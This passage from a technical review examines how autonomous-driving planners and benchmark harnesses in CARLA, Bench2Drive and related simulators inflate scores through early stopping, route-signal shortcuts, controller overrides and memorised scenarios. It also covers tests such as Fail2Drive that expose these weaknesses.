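This rises with x for every k, so on average stopping early lowers the score. But driving on can add little. If TF++'s infractions were all collisions with cars, k would be about 11.9 on a test route. The car would score 4.9 by stopping at 11.5% of the route, 7.2 at the halfway point and 7.7 at the end, so driving the second half adds half a point.

Under the new formula, a planner that drives well and can foresee a collision can still score higher by stopping early. A car that has completed 60% of a route without an infraction has 60 points. If it is certain to hit one car before the end, continuing can earn it at most 100 / 1.7, or about 59. CARLA's announcement that early stopping "will no longer be valid" holds for stopping at a fixed distance, but not for every early stop.

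### Slow driving and stop signs on Leaderboard 1.0

The first leaderboard had simpler loopholes. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that it didn't penalise slow driving and that planners could ignore stop signs entirely. Driving slowly also made pedestrians irrelevant, because a slow car has time to stop for them. The original TF++ chose among target speeds of at most 8 m/s, about 29 km/h. A car braking at 6 m/s² needs 5 metres to stop from that speed, compared with 16 metres from 50 km/h. The first version of PlanT received no information about pedestrians, ignored stop signs and drove unnaturally slowly, yet it performed as well as the expert planner it had learned from.

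CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* includes a penalty factor of 0.8 for running a stop sign, but *TransFuser* reports that none of its submissions had a stop-sign infraction and leaves the penalty out of its formula. Perhaps the secret routes rarely tested stop signs. According to *LangProp* (2024), the penalty was switched off on Longest6, a set of longer public routes, and *LangProp* kept to that convention.

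Even where the penalty applied, it was light. *DriveMLM* (2023) compares two planners on routes in one CARLA town and finds that ThinkTwice has the higher driving score, while InterFuser drives further between interventions. The paper attributes the difference to ThinkTwice often crossing stop lines, which lowers its driving score only slightly.

These loopholes mostly show what the test didn't require. A designer who leaves out pedestrians because they never affect the result is fitting the planner to the benchmark. A slow planner, however, may simply have learned from a slow expert. Leaderboard 2.0 closed the speed loophole with its minimum-speed penalty, and TF++ then needed target speeds of up to 72 km/h.

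### Driving on after a crash

CARLA's scores give planners an incentive to drive badly after a collision. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT 2.0 often keeps accelerating after a collision and hits something else, but they attribute this to its training rather than to the score. The planner learned only from successful drives, so it has no example of what to do after a crash and continues driving normally.

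They point out that this can still help, because the car may push its way out and finish the route. The car could also wait for the staged incident to time out, after which the simulator removes the other vehicles and applies a smaller penalty. But the harness may declare a waiting car blocked and end the route. Under CARLA's rules, the incident times out after four minutes, but the route ends if the car takes no action for three minutes, so a planner that waits may have to keep moving a little.

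The table works out an invented case in which the car has hit another vehicle halfway along an otherwise clean route.

| What the car does next | Score, Leaderboard 2.0 | Score, Leaderboard 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Waits for the timeout, then finishes the route | 42 | 48 |
| Pushes on, hits two more cars and finishes | 22 | 32 |
| Stays where it is until the harness ends the route | 30 | 29 |

Staying put scores higher than pushing through two more cars under the old formula, but slightly lower under the new one. The change that removed the reward for stopping early therefore also increased the incentive to drive on after a crash. A human driver would be expected to stay at the scene, which scores the lowest of the three options under the new formula.

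Waiting can also avoid a collision penalty. Gerstenecker and colleagues note that CARLA doesn't penalise a collision between vehicles if the ego vehicle is stationary. They removed such collisions from their training data, where these would otherwise have counted as clean driving. If the exemption also applied on the 2024 test server, CarLLaVA could stop in an intersection without being penalised when another vehicle hit it.

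### Is stopping early cheating?

Stopping early exploits the score in the sense defined at the start. TF++'s score rises fivefold while its ability to drive stays the same, and its designers chose the behaviour because the formula rewards it. TF++ stops at a fixed distance whether or not anything is wrong, and CarLLaVA checks only its steering angle. The stops are therefore hard to defend as prudence, although a real automated vehicle should pull over when it can't continue safely.

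Stopping early would be cheating only if it broke a rule or was concealed. CARLA's terms let the organisers exclude a team for actions that "deviate from the spirit" of the leaderboard, and its notice about the new formula uses similar words for early stopping. But that notice came after the 2024 challenge and announced no sanctions. Both teams described the stop in their reports, and Zimmerlin and colleagues also published their code and proposed a repair. They argue that the formula forced entrants to stop early to remain competitive. The scores support this argument. On the validation routes, TF++ scored between 0.70 and 1.08 when it did not stop early, while the best earlier entry on the sensor track had an official score of 1.23.

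Stopping early also distorted the ranking less than its effect on TF++ suggests. If every planner stops at its own best distance, the formula gives each a score of 100 / (e · L · (−ln I)), which is higher for planners with fewer infractions per kilometre. The ranking then reflects how well they avoid infractions in the first kilometre or two. Renz and colleagues report beating the sensor track's previous best entry by 458%, and some of that is better driving, since LRM hit 1.64 vehicles per kilometre and CarLLaVA 1.17. But those scores are almost no evidence of whether a planner could finish a 10-kilometre route, the task Leaderboard 2.0 set.

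## Route signals that do part of the driving

Stopping early lowers route completion, the other factor in CARLA's driving score. On Leaderboard 1.0 and similar routes, learned planners completed far more of the route than expected from their training. Small steering errors compound in closed loop, so a planner trained only on recorded expert drives should eventually leave the road on a route of a kilometre or more. The leading planners were not specially trained to recover from such errors, yet TransFuser completed 93% of the distance on Longest6 and almost never left its route.

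*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* explains this by the target points, the coordinates that tell the planner where its route leads.

### How target points reset steering errors

On the routes in that study, target points lie in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart. The expert in the training data always drives through them, so a network learns to steer towards the nearest one. If the car has drifted, steering towards that point brings it back to the middle of the lane, where the view resembles the training data again.

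The planner from an earlier example drifts to the right by 10 centimetres per second. At 8 m/s, it would be almost 19 metres off its path after 1.5 kilometres. If it returns to the lane centre at every target point, it never gets more than about 40 centimetres off.

The researchers tested this by training three networks based on their own version of TransFuser. The first received target points as its route signal. The second received plain commands such as "turn right", which contain no information about where the lane is. The third also received commands, but trained on extra views from a camera shifted by up to a metre and turned by up to 5 degrees, a common way to teach recovery. The researchers tested the networks on 16 routes in two towns absent from the training data, then repeated the main comparison with AIM, a simpler network that uses only a camera.

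| Network | Route signal | Route completed (%) | Route deviations per km | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | commands | 56 | 0.86 | 32 |
| TransFuser, shifted views | commands | 54 | 0.99 | 35 |
| TransFuser | target points | 84 | 0.00 | 39 |
| AIM | commands | 50 | 0.96 | 27 |
| AIM | target points | 86 | 0.00 | 26 |

A route deviation means the car took a wrong turn or got more than 30 metres from its lane. Target points eliminated route deviations in both networks and raised route completion by 28 and 36 points. AIM's driving score still didn't rise, presumably because a car that gets further commits more infractions. TransFuser's rose by 7 points, but scores varied by 8 or 9 points between training runs.

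The comparison alone doesn't show that the networks steer towards the points, since a coordinate also describes the route more precisely than a command. The researchers therefore forced the car out of its lane and looked at what each network planned. Networks given target points planned a path that bent towards the nearest point and led back to the lane. TransFuser got stuck on the pavement when it was given commands instead.

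This is a shortcut, and it works in the test because the points are placed the same way there as in the training data. The points also gave planners advertised as needing no detailed map some of the information in that map, namely where the lane centres are.

### Cutting corners

Steering straight at a target point goes wrong when the road to it bends. If a car is 15 metres before a right-angled corner and its target point is 15 metres beyond it, a straight line to the point misses the corner by more than 10 metres. The networks don't cut corners that sharply, but in the paper's examples both TransFuser and TCP, another leading planner, angle their path towards a point beyond a bend and drive into the opposing lane.

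In one of these scenes, TransFuser had mapped the road ahead quite accurately, so it had detected the bend, but it didn't use that information in planning. The researchers suspected global average pooling, a step that averages the network's features over the whole scene and so loses information about where things are. They replaced it with a transformer decoder, which keeps the features in a grid and lets the planner use those from particular locations.

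The new decoder raised route completion from 84% to 93% and cut collisions with static objects from 1.04 to 0.55 per kilometre. In these tests, static objects stand only outside the lanes, so hitting one means the car has left its lane. Adding the shifted camera views cut these collisions further, to 0.10 per kilometre, but lowered route completion to 90%. Together, the two changes raised the driving score from 39 to 49. Shifted views had done little for the network with commands, so they seem to complement the target points more than replace them.

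The same study found a second bias, in how the networks set their speed. The expert drove at one of four target speeds (29, 18, 7 or 0 km/h). TransFuser predicts future positions at fixed times, and when it's unclear whether the expert would drive on or stop, it predicts positions in between. It therefore slows down near a green light that might change, to intermediate speeds the expert never used.

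To see whether this mattered, the researchers had the network output a path and a probability for each target speed. If the network gives 29 km/h a 70% probability and stopping 30%, the car drives at 29 km/h when it uses the most likely speed and at about 20 km/h when it uses the weighted average. Using the most likely speed led to 1.25 collisions with vehicles per kilometre and a driving score of 40. Averaging led to 0.83 collisions per kilometre and a score of 50, about the same as with predicted positions. Slowing down when uncertain is sensible, so this bias is hard to call an exploit, though the score also benefited from Leaderboard 1.0 having no penalty for driving slowly.

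These changes produced TF++, the planner that Zimmerlin and colleagues later programmed to stop early. It scored 69 on Longest6, compared with 58 for the best earlier planners. In the two unseen towns it scored 70, compared with 39 for the TransFuser it started from. Of that gain in the unseen towns, 10 points came from longer training and three times as much data, and another 10 came from a hand-written rule that remembers detected stop signs, rather than from correcting biases.

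### A bias that outlasted its first repair

TF++ still depended heavily on its target points. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth et al., 2025) describes two failures that persisted even in clear weather and light traffic. If the target point lay in the next lane, the car steered hard towards it and ignored the vehicles in between. If the point was far away, or behind the car in a roundabout, the planned path became incoherent.

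They attribute this partly to where the target point enters the network. TF++ first combines its sensor data into a plan, and then a small final stage adjusts the path using the target point. That stage is too simple to balance the point against the scene, so the path tends to follow the point. The stage also adjusts only the path, so the speed no longer fits the steering once the car has left its route.

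Nguyen and colleagues removed the final stage and input the point alongside the sensor features. The driving score rose from 34.1 to 40.7 on an updated version of Longest6 and from 84.9 to 87.3 on Bench2Drive. They suspected that one point contains too little information about a manoeuvre such as a lane change, so they gave the network the previous, current and next points. This raised the scores to 42.1 and 89.3, although the gain on Longest6 is smaller than the variation between training runs.

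Most kinds of infraction became rarer, but route deviations became more common. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the car no longer snaps back towards the target points after leaving its route. This is good evidence for the 2023 account, because some of the errors that the target points had masked returned when the car relied less on those points.

### When the test harness steers

The planners above learned to follow target points, but in Bench2Drive the test harness could do this for them. Bench2Drive's default controller turns a planner's trajectory into steering, throttle and brake, and *Comfortably Stuck* reports that this controller often discards the planner's steering.

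The controller calculates one steering angle towards a point about 4 metres along the planner's trajectory and another towards the route's target point. It uses the target-point angle whenever that angle is smaller or the car is tracking its path badly. This rule was meant to reduce jitter on straight roads and help with sudden turns, but in some scenarios it replaced the planner's steering in more than half of the frames.

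This can help or hurt a planner. Suppose a planner's path wrongly veers 14 degrees on a straight road with the target point straight ahead. The controller steers at 0 degrees, so the mistake has no effect. But if the path veers the same 14 degrees to get around a parked car, the controller steers into the car.

The group measured the effect on Dev10, ten Bench2Drive routes, by running UniAD and VAD with the replacement switched off. They then also corrected the target points, as described below. For comparison, they ran a car that uses no sensor data, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers only towards the target point.

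| Planner | Default harness | Planner's own steering | Own steering and corrected target points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.42 | 19.76 | 26.06 |
| VAD | 52.37 | 52.49 | 59.32 |
| Constant speed | 48.57 | – | – |

UniAD lost almost two thirds of its driving score when it had to steer for itself, and the number of routes it finished without an infraction fell from three to none. VAD's score hardly changed. With only ten routes, one route can move the average by up to ten points, but UniAD's 34-point loss must have come from at least four routes.

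UniAD's score includes driving done by the test harness. UniAD did not exploit the benchmark, because its network is older than the benchmark and learned no trick for it. VAD ran under the same rule and evidently didn't need the help, so the two planners differed greatly in skill despite default scores of 53 and 52.

The constant-speed car, a blind baseline like Ego-MLP on nuScenes, came within five points of both planners, which shows how little those scores required. Bench2Drive's short routes make this possible, because a car that reaches the end but hits one vehicle still keeps 60 of its 100 points. VAD's corrected score is 11 points higher than the baseline's, but that is little more than one route's worth.

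This result suggests that blindness alone does not explain why AD-MLP, the other blind planner, scored only 18.05 on Bench2Drive's full set. A planner can evidently ignore its surroundings and still score much higher if it gets good directions. The two scores come from different sets of routes, so the size of the gap means little.

### Target points at unfamiliar distances

The harness also placed target points differently from the training data. In the recordings, the point stayed about 5 metres ahead of the car and moved smoothly along the route. In the test, the harness used a thinned-out version of the route, so the point was much further away and jumped ahead by tens of metres at a time. For UniAD, the point was behind the car in 13.7% of frames, and its median distance was 64.6 metres, on routes only about 150 metres long. For VAD, the median was 16.6 metres. Both planners used the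 same harness, so the difference must come from where each drove.

The mismatch also affects UniAD and VAD, which plan from commands instead of target points, because the harness reads the command from the same place on the route as the target point. At 5 m/s, a planner gets the command one second before it reaches a point 5 metres ahead, but 13 seconds before it reaches a point 64.6 metres ahead. A planner trained on the shorter delay may start turning long before the junction. By the time it gets there, the command may already have changed to "straight".

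The distant points may also have made the controller replace the planner's steering more often. A point 3 metres to the side is at an angle of 10 degrees when it is 16.6 metres ahead, but less than 3 degrees when it is 64.6 metres ahead. Since the controller tends to use the smaller angle, a distant target point should override the planner more easily. The group didn't test this, but it could help explain why the controller masked UniAD's steering in particular.

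Their repair follows the full route and keeps the target point at least 4.06 metres ahead, a minimum they took from the training data and didn't tune for the score. This brought the median distance to just over 6 metres for both planners and raised their scores by 6 or 7 points on the ten routes. A gain that size could come from one route, so the evidence for the mismatch is weaker than the evidence for the steering replacement.

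### UniAD's score on all 220 routes

The group concludes that UniAD's standing on Bench2Drive is largely an artefact of the harness. UniAD's corrected score on the ten routes is half its default score, which supports this conclusion, but the drop is smaller on the full benchmark.

| Planner | First published | Published later | Corrected harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 37.72 | 45.81 | 37.58 |
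| VAD | 39.42 | 42.35 | 46.18 |

On all 220 routes, UniAD's corrected score is 8 points (18%) below the figure that most papers cite. It almost matches the score that Jia and colleagues gave in the first version of their Bench2Drive paper, before they revised their results. The group that corrected the score doesn't report its own run of the full benchmark with the default harness, so some of the drop may come from other differences between the two set-ups or from the usual variation between runs.

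UniAD led VAD by 3.5 points in the later published figures but trails it by 8.6 with the corrected harness. The steering replacement can't explain the scores at the top of the benchmark, because only UniAD and VAD use the default controller among the eight models the group tested.

Other planners' controllers also affect their scores. *SimLingo* describes a version of TCP whose driving score rose from 45.65 to 63.45 when the researchers tuned its controller to suit new training data. *Known Issues*, a page of notes on Nguyen and colleagues' software, estimates that better tuning would add 5 to 7 points to TF++'s score on Bench2Drive. Any real car needs a controller, so tuning one is fair, but a difference of a few points between two planners may reflect their controllers more than their networks.

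### When a route signal is a legitimate input

A car needs directions, and CARLA gives target points to every entrant, so using them breaks no rule. Real cars can also carry detailed maps. Whether a route signal hides a planner's weaknesses depends on what the score is meant to measure.

*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes that commands like "go left", which navigation tools commonly provide, are enough for human drivers. A driver given such a command still has to find the lane by sight, whereas a target point in the middle of the lane partly reveals where the lane is. A high score with target points is therefore weak evidence that a planner can find and keep its lane from camera images. It is better evidence about a system that would have equally accurate points in real driving.

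Steering towards route points requires an accurate map and accurate positioning. In CARLA, the map is exact. The satellite position is off by about 0.7 metres on average, but TF++ uses filtering to reduce the error to less than 0.1 metres. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* warns that real maps and positioning may not be this accurate. If the points were 2 metres to one side, a planner that steers towards them would drive along the edge of its lane or over it.

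Some planners avoid target points for this reason. *ORION* (2025) describes a model that gets only commands, and calls it free of detailed maps because it receives no lane-centre locations. The model scores 77.74 on Bench2Drive. Models with target points have scored higher, but they also differ in training data and design, so we can't tell from the ranking how much the target points help.

Testing one model with each signal in turn is more informative. SimLingo scores 85.07 with target points and 86.08 with commands, and its paper concludes that the model doesn't need the target-point shortcut. *SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 88.16 with target points and 87.29 with commands for its own model.

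SimLingo seems able to do without target points on Bench2Drive. At 0.86 deviations per kilometre, the 2023 TransFuser with commands would leave a 150-metre route about once in eight runs, which would lower its score by several points. SimLingo's score shows no such drop, perhaps because it trained on camera views shifted by up to 1.5 metres and turned by up to 20 degrees. But short routes leave little time for errors to build up, so it's unclear whether SimLingo could do without target points over several kilometres.

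A planner can also score well while ignoring some of its route commands. Xie and colleagues tested SimLingo on empty roads with every light green, so its only task was to follow commands. It made nearly all the turns but only 15% of the left lane changes and 7% of the right ones. Judging from the percentages, the sample was probably only about 60 lane changes, but SimLingo's score of 86.08 with commands clearly doesn't show that it follows them all.

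NAVSIM has the same weakness. In *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Hua, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed or randomized the navigation commands that TransFuser receives on NAVSIM. It scored 84.0 with the correct commands, 84.4 with none and 84.7 with random ones. In most of these scenes, the planner can probably infer what to do for the next few seconds from the surroundings and the car's own motion. But a wrong command can do harm that the average score doesn't reveal. In one roundabout, the command "turn right" made the released model plan a path against the traffic.

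Hua and colleagues found that a more detailed route signal helps. Their model scored 85.9 with no route information, 86.1 with commands and 87.7 with four points along the road ahead. They point out that ordinary navigation services can provide such a path, and they added noise to imitate positioning errors, which makes the points a fairer input than exact lane centres. Adding written turn-by-turn directions raised the score to 88.2, but the directions include timings calculated from the human driver's future trajectory, so some of that gain may come from giving the model part of the answer.

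Even an accurate route signal can be unsafe to follow right away, such as when it calls for a change into a lane another car occupies. Xie and colleagues note that older driving systems had a separate component that checked the route against traffic before acting on it, whereas an end-to-end network has to learn to do this. They tested this ability on 150 Bench2Drive routes where the planner gets an unsafe instruction just as a hazard appears. SimLingo scored 72.8, about 12 points below its normal result. With an added prompt to put instructions first, it scored 56.3 and had 166 collisions.

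Xie and colleagues' own model, which first predicts whether to follow, delay or override the instruction, scored 85.9 with 38 collisions. On the empty roads, it made about two thirds of the lane changes, while SimLingo made none when given the instructions as sentences. Both tests are needed because a planner could look safe in the hazard test by ignoring every instruction, or do well on the empty roads by obeying every one.

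## Planners that recognise the test scenario

CARLA stages its difficult situations from scripts. Leaderboard 2.0 has 38 kinds of scenario, and each kind uses the same few props in nearly the same arrangement wherever it appears. A construction site, for example, has a warning sign and traffic cones in the planner's lane. A planner trained on these scenarios can learn one response to each arrangement instead of learning to find free road, and it can score just as well as long as the test uses the same scripts.

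Changing only the routes doesn't consistently lower planners' scores. Version 0.0.4 of Bench2Drive keeps the 44 scenario types but replaces all 220 routes. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists driving scores on both versions. SimLingo went from 85.07 to 86.55 and TF++ from 84.21 to 86.52, while AutoMoT, a newer model, fell from 89.68 to 84.32. AutoMoT may have relied partly on familiar routes. Researchers have to alter the scenarios themselves to find out whether planners merely recognise them.

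### PDM-Lite, the planner that others imitate

Most of the leading models learned these scenarios from PDM-Lite, a privileged rule-based planner modelled on PDM-Closed. According to *DriveLM* (2023), PDM-Lite plans a path through the target points on CARLA's map, forecasts other road users two seconds ahead and sets its target speed with IDM. If it predicts a collision at that speed, it sets the target to zero. To get around an obstacle, it shifts a short stretch of its route into the neighbouring lane.

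Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) explain in *CaRL* that PDM-Lite reads the type and parameters of each coming scenario from the benchmark's software, and solves some with scenario-specific rules. They suggest viewing PDM-Lite more as a tool for labelling training data than as a planner. *PlanRL* (2026) adds that PDM-Lite uses different settings for different scenarios, which takes a lot of manual tuning.

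PDM-Lite has a driving score of 97.02 on Bench2Drive and completes 92.27% of the routes without an infraction. In the main comparison in *BLUE* (Ling, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 10 of the 19 planners imitate PDM-Lite, including the six with the highest driving scores (86.86 to 90.58).

A teacher with privileged information can be hard to imitate. By default, PDM-Lite slows down for a pedestrian who is still hidden behind a parked car. A network with cameras can't see that pedestrian, so it has to learn to predict from the rest of the scene when one is likely to step out. Zimmerlin and colleagues changed PDM-Lite to brake later, once the pedestrian was in plain view. Models trained on the new demonstrations hit about a quarter as many pedestrians, although PDM-Lite's own collision rate stayed the same.

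### PlanT 2.0 and its scores

PlanT 2.0 is a network that Gerstenecker and colleagues trained on about 500,000 samples of PDM-Lite's driving. Its main input is a list of boxes giving the true position, size, orientation and speed of each relevant object, and it receives no images. Researchers can therefore move or delete one object and see how the plan changes.

The planner has a driving score of 92.4 on Bench2Drive, higher than any earlier learned planner. On Longest6 v2, the set of longer routes converted to Leaderboard 2.0, it scores 74.7, compared with 73 for PDM-Lite.

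PlanT 2.0 beats its teacher, PDM-Lite, by 1.7 points on Longest6 v2, but it could have gained those points by driving slightly faster, without handling any hazard better. PDM-Lite finishes every route there, but Jaeger and colleagues found that it averages just 12.5 km/h and incurs 4.5 times as many penalties for slow driving as CaRL. Longest6 v2 also has only seven types of scenario. On the long validation routes, which contain 36 types, PDM-Lite's normalised driving score is 61.55 and PlanT 2.0's is 28.6.

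PlanT 2.0 also scored no worse on Bench2Drive when its designers removed the map of the surrounding road from its input. It scored 93.3 without the map, and the difference from its score with the map was well within the variation between training runs. Its designers think many of CARLA's scenarios can be solved without awareness of the surroundings.

### What happens when the scene changes

Gerstenecker and colleagues altered individual scenes and examined the resulting plans. In one, they moved a construction site from the ego vehicle's lane to the opposite lane. PlanT 2.0 still planned its usual swerve into the opposite lane, towards the obstacle. It also planned a swerve when they moved the site to the right. When they left the site in the lane but removed the cones, it planned no swerve, even though the large warning sign was still there.

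In the demonstrations, cones appear only at sites that block the ego vehicle's lane, so their presence is enough to predict the swerve. The planner's input includes static objects only if they belong to a construction scenario. Any static object in training therefore indicated a construction site, which made the shortcut even easier to learn.

The designers made a similar choice for pedestrians, giving the planner only those who are moving. Otherwise, it might wait for a standing pedestrian who is scripted to move only when the car comes closer. The filter avoids this deadlock in CARLA, but a real car needs to know about people standing at the kerb. The designers chose this filter to suit the simulator, whereas the network learned the cone shortcut by itself.

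PlanT 2.0 also failed when the car was moved closer to a construction site. It planned a good path from a moderate distance, but from close up it didn't steer more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle. Its training data contain little variation in lane changes, because few scenarios require one and PDM-Lite follows nearly the same path every time. Even on a familiar path, PlanT 2.0 sometimes scrapes an obstacle, because it learned from PDM-Lite, which passes so close that a small error causes contact.

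The researchers then rotated the car in four scenes where an obstacle blocked its lane and oncoming traffic blocked the other. While the car faced straight ahead, the planner kept its target speed low. At 10 to 15 degrees, the target speed jumped to normal driving speed, which would take the car into the oncoming traffic. PDM-Lite, the teacher, pulls out only when the other lane is free, and the training data contain only successful manoeuvres, so a car at an angle in those data always has a clear road. The planner can infer from the angle what the teacher saw, just as a planner on nuScenes can infer from ego status that the human has seen a reason to brake. Training on shifted and rotated positions reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

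In another scenario, a parked car pulls out in front of the ego vehicle. PlanT 2.0 brakes before the parked car moves, because the arrangement of parked cars is unique to this scenario and the planner has learned to predict the next two seconds of driving, including the braking. But CARLA times the pull-out based on the ego vehicle's speed. Braking early delays the trigger, so the ego vehicle gets closer to the still-parked car than it did in training. At less than 6 metres, the planner accelerates to 36 km/h and hits the car as it pulls out. PDM-Lite's demonstrations contain no late cut-ins, so a car that is still parked at that distance presumably resembles one that PDM-Lite drove past.

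PlanT 2.0 infers the car's speed from the scene. It does not take speed as an input because including it caused causal confusion. Raising the speed limit from 50 to 120 km/h in a scene with a crossing pedestrian moved the planned stop closer to the pedestrian, as if the car were going faster and needed more room to brake.

These experiments identify the cues behind the plans, but they don't measure how often the shortcuts cause a crash. Several use a single scene, and the researchers mostly examined the plan without having the car drive it.

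### Leaving out the test town

The validation routes are all in Town13, which supplied almost 40% of PlanT 2.0's training data. When Gerstenecker and colleagues trained the planner without that town, its normalised score fell from 28.6 to 13.4. Zimmerlin and colleagues found a similar drop for TF++, from 4.94 to 2.12.

Familiarity with the town probably explains part of the drop in score. PlanT 2.0's dataset builds on the one for TF++, whose Town13 recordings came from short pieces of the validation routes. The higher score therefore comes from a planner that had probably trained on parts of its test routes.

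But leaving out Town13 also made the training data less varied, because the researchers repeated samples from the other towns to keep the dataset the same size. They didn't test how much of the drop in score came from losing variety alone, which they could have done by removing an equally large share of data from another town. Without Town13, the planner still completed 83.4% of the route length, down from 90.6%, so most of the drop came from additional infractions.

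### Fail2Drive's paired routes

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested for such shortcuts in closed loop and on planners that use cameras. The benchmark has 100 pairs of routes in Town13, averaging 219 metres. The routes in a pair have the same location and traffic settings, but one is familiar and the other contains one of 17 new kinds of scenario, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian would normally cross. The rules forbid training on the new scenarios.

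They ran seven learned planners three times each, along with PDMLite-F2D, a version of PDM-Lite they extended to handle the new scenes. HiP-AD is a six-camera planner. Success means finishing a route without an infraction.

| Planner | Main input | Success, familiar (%) | Success, altered (%) | Driving score, familiar | Driving score, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | camera | 39.1 | 31.4 | 24.7 | 24.5 |
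| UniAD | cameras | 36.3 | 27.6 | 47.5 | 44.0 |
| ORION | cameras | 52.0 | 46.0 | 53.0 | 51.2 |
| HiP-AD | cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 74.1 | 67.1 |
| SimLingo | camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 82.6 | 71.7 |
| TF++ | camera and lidar | 78.5 | 61.1 | 83.3 | 75.4 |
| PlanT 2.0 | true object positions | 85.0 | 58.0 | 87.8 | 73.3 |
| PDMLite-F2D | true positions, rules | 97.0 | 95.3 | 95.6 | 94.0 |

The learned planners' success rates were on average 22.8%, or 15 percentage points, lower on the altered routes than on the familiar ones. PlanT 2.0 had the highest success rate on the familiar routes but also the largest fall, which put it behind TF++ on the altered ones. Driving scores fell by only about 9% on average, because one collision takes away only part of a car's score.

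PDMLite-F2D's performance barely fell, but its designers wrote the extension for these scenarios, whereas the learned planners had not been trained on them. This result therefore doesn't show that rules generalise better.

How far scores fall depends strongly on what changed. The next table shows the percentage change in the harmonic mean of driving score and success rate for the four planners that did well on familiar routes.

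| What the altered scene requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TF++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New behaviour, such as waiting at a blocked road | −47 | −64 | −44 | −60 |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | −27 | −32 | −31 | −44 |
| Braking for an unfamiliar object | −6 | −9 | −8 | −6 |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | +4 | −6 | −2 | −14 |

The first row overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. In three of its four kinds of scenario, the familiar route contains no hazard, so the row compares a blocked road with an open one. Even a hazard from the training data would lower the score compared with an open road. The second and third rows are better evidence because their familiar routes contain a standard version of the same problem.

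The steering results confirm what the researchers had found in PlanT 2.0's plans. When they removed the cones from construction sites, PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell from 100 to 0. TF++ seems to rely on the warning sign instead, since its score fell from 33 to 0 without it. SimLingo's score fell only from 76 to 56. With obstacles built from other CARLA objects, all four planners scored between 11 and 23, even though the obstacles were plainly visible to the cameras and the lidar.

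These zeros are less dramatic than they look, because the harmonic mean is zero whenever no run succeeds, even if every car reaches the end after one collision. Each kind of scenario also has only about six routes, so a result for one variation may come from just one or two.

Planners also made mistakes when a different kind of road user behaved in a familiar way. In CARLA's standard scenarios, only emergency vehicles take the ego vehicle's right of way. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided more often when an ordinary car did so. SimLingo hit pedestrians walking along the road in 87% of runs, and its written commentary often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

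The planners did much better at braking for unfamiliar objects. Three of the four still obeyed stop signs partly covered by snow or stickers. HiP-AD and TF++ were more likely to react correctly to deer and zebras than to pigs and crocodiles, perhaps because long legs look more like a pedestrian's. What the planners learned about when to slow down evidently generalises better than what they learned about how to get around an obstacle.

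### Later results on Fail2Drive

Newer planners have done better. Huang and colleagues report that BridgeDrive has an average success rate of 85.0% across familiar and altered routes, compared with about 70% for TF++ and 72% for PlanT 2.0.

One system adds hand-written driving skills to existing models. On Fail2Drive, it raised AutoMoT's average success rate from 64% to 82% before its developers had done any development work on that benchmark. BridgeDrive reached 96.5% with the system after they revised the skills using some of the benchmark's routes, so the first result is better evidence of generalisation.

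*RoG-DAgger* (2026) supports the view that narrow demonstrations cause many of the failures. It trains a model on situations that arise from the model's own driving, including those just before the model would need help. The trained model's success rate on the altered routes is about 11 points higher than SimLingo's. It also slows down and stops at a fully blocked road, although its training included no such scenario.

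### Are the tests fair to the planners?

PlanT 2.0 gets true object positions, so its shortcuts might not occur in planners that have to detect objects from sensor data. Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but Fail2Drive largely resolves it by showing that planners with cameras also fail when familiar cues disappear. Zimmerlin and colleagues had already seen TF++ pull out around a construction site and then stay in the wrong lane once the cones left the camera image, although the lidar still detected them. The individual cues carry over less well than the general failure, as TF++'s reliance on the warning sign shows.

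PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects as input, which also makes its failures easier to interpret. They can't come from failing to detect an obstacle, so the fault lies in planning. The exception is objects that its designers left out of the input, such as roadside fences, which it hits in one scenario.

It is harder to say whether the altered scenes are fair. Some are deliberately deceptive, such as a wall across the road with a picture of more road printed on it. All four stronger planners scored zero in the wall scenario, but one of its five versions is plain brick, so the picture can't be the only reason. A construction site without cones is a much more ordinary problem, and a human driver should be able to get around it.

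The researchers use PDMLite-F2D to check that each scene is solvable. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) shows a weakness of such checks. In one of its tests, a vending machine stands partly in the lane but leaves enough room to pass. The rule-based expert hit it in all 36 runs, while HiP-AD passed cleanly in 20. A check based on the expert would have wrongly rejected this scene as impossible. That error would make a benchmark too easy. A benchmark could still be unfairly hard, because a scene that a planner with advance knowledge can solve may be too hard for one with a camera.

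Networks trained on CARLA demonstrations can learn to stop at a blocked road, so it seems fair to expect a planner to do so even if no demonstration included one. Bulat and colleagues narrowed the gap between two parked cars until the ego vehicle couldn't get through. TF++ stopped in all 12 runs with a blocked gap and HiP-AD in 11. SimLingo and BridgeDrive never stopped, and BridgeDrive pushed one parked car up to 55 metres. A planner can evidently have a high average on Fail2Drive without having learned to stop when the road is blocked.

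The driving score unfairly penalised planners for stopping at the blocked gaps. SimLingo averaged 52.2 by forcing its way through, while the planners that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6. Fail2Drive reduces this problem by removing the obstacle after 60 seconds, so a planner that waits can still finish.

Some of these failures are clearly specific to CARLA, such as the loop in which early braking delays the parked car. But the general weakness also appears on nuPlan, where planners did much worse when researchers added rare obstacles to recorded scenes.

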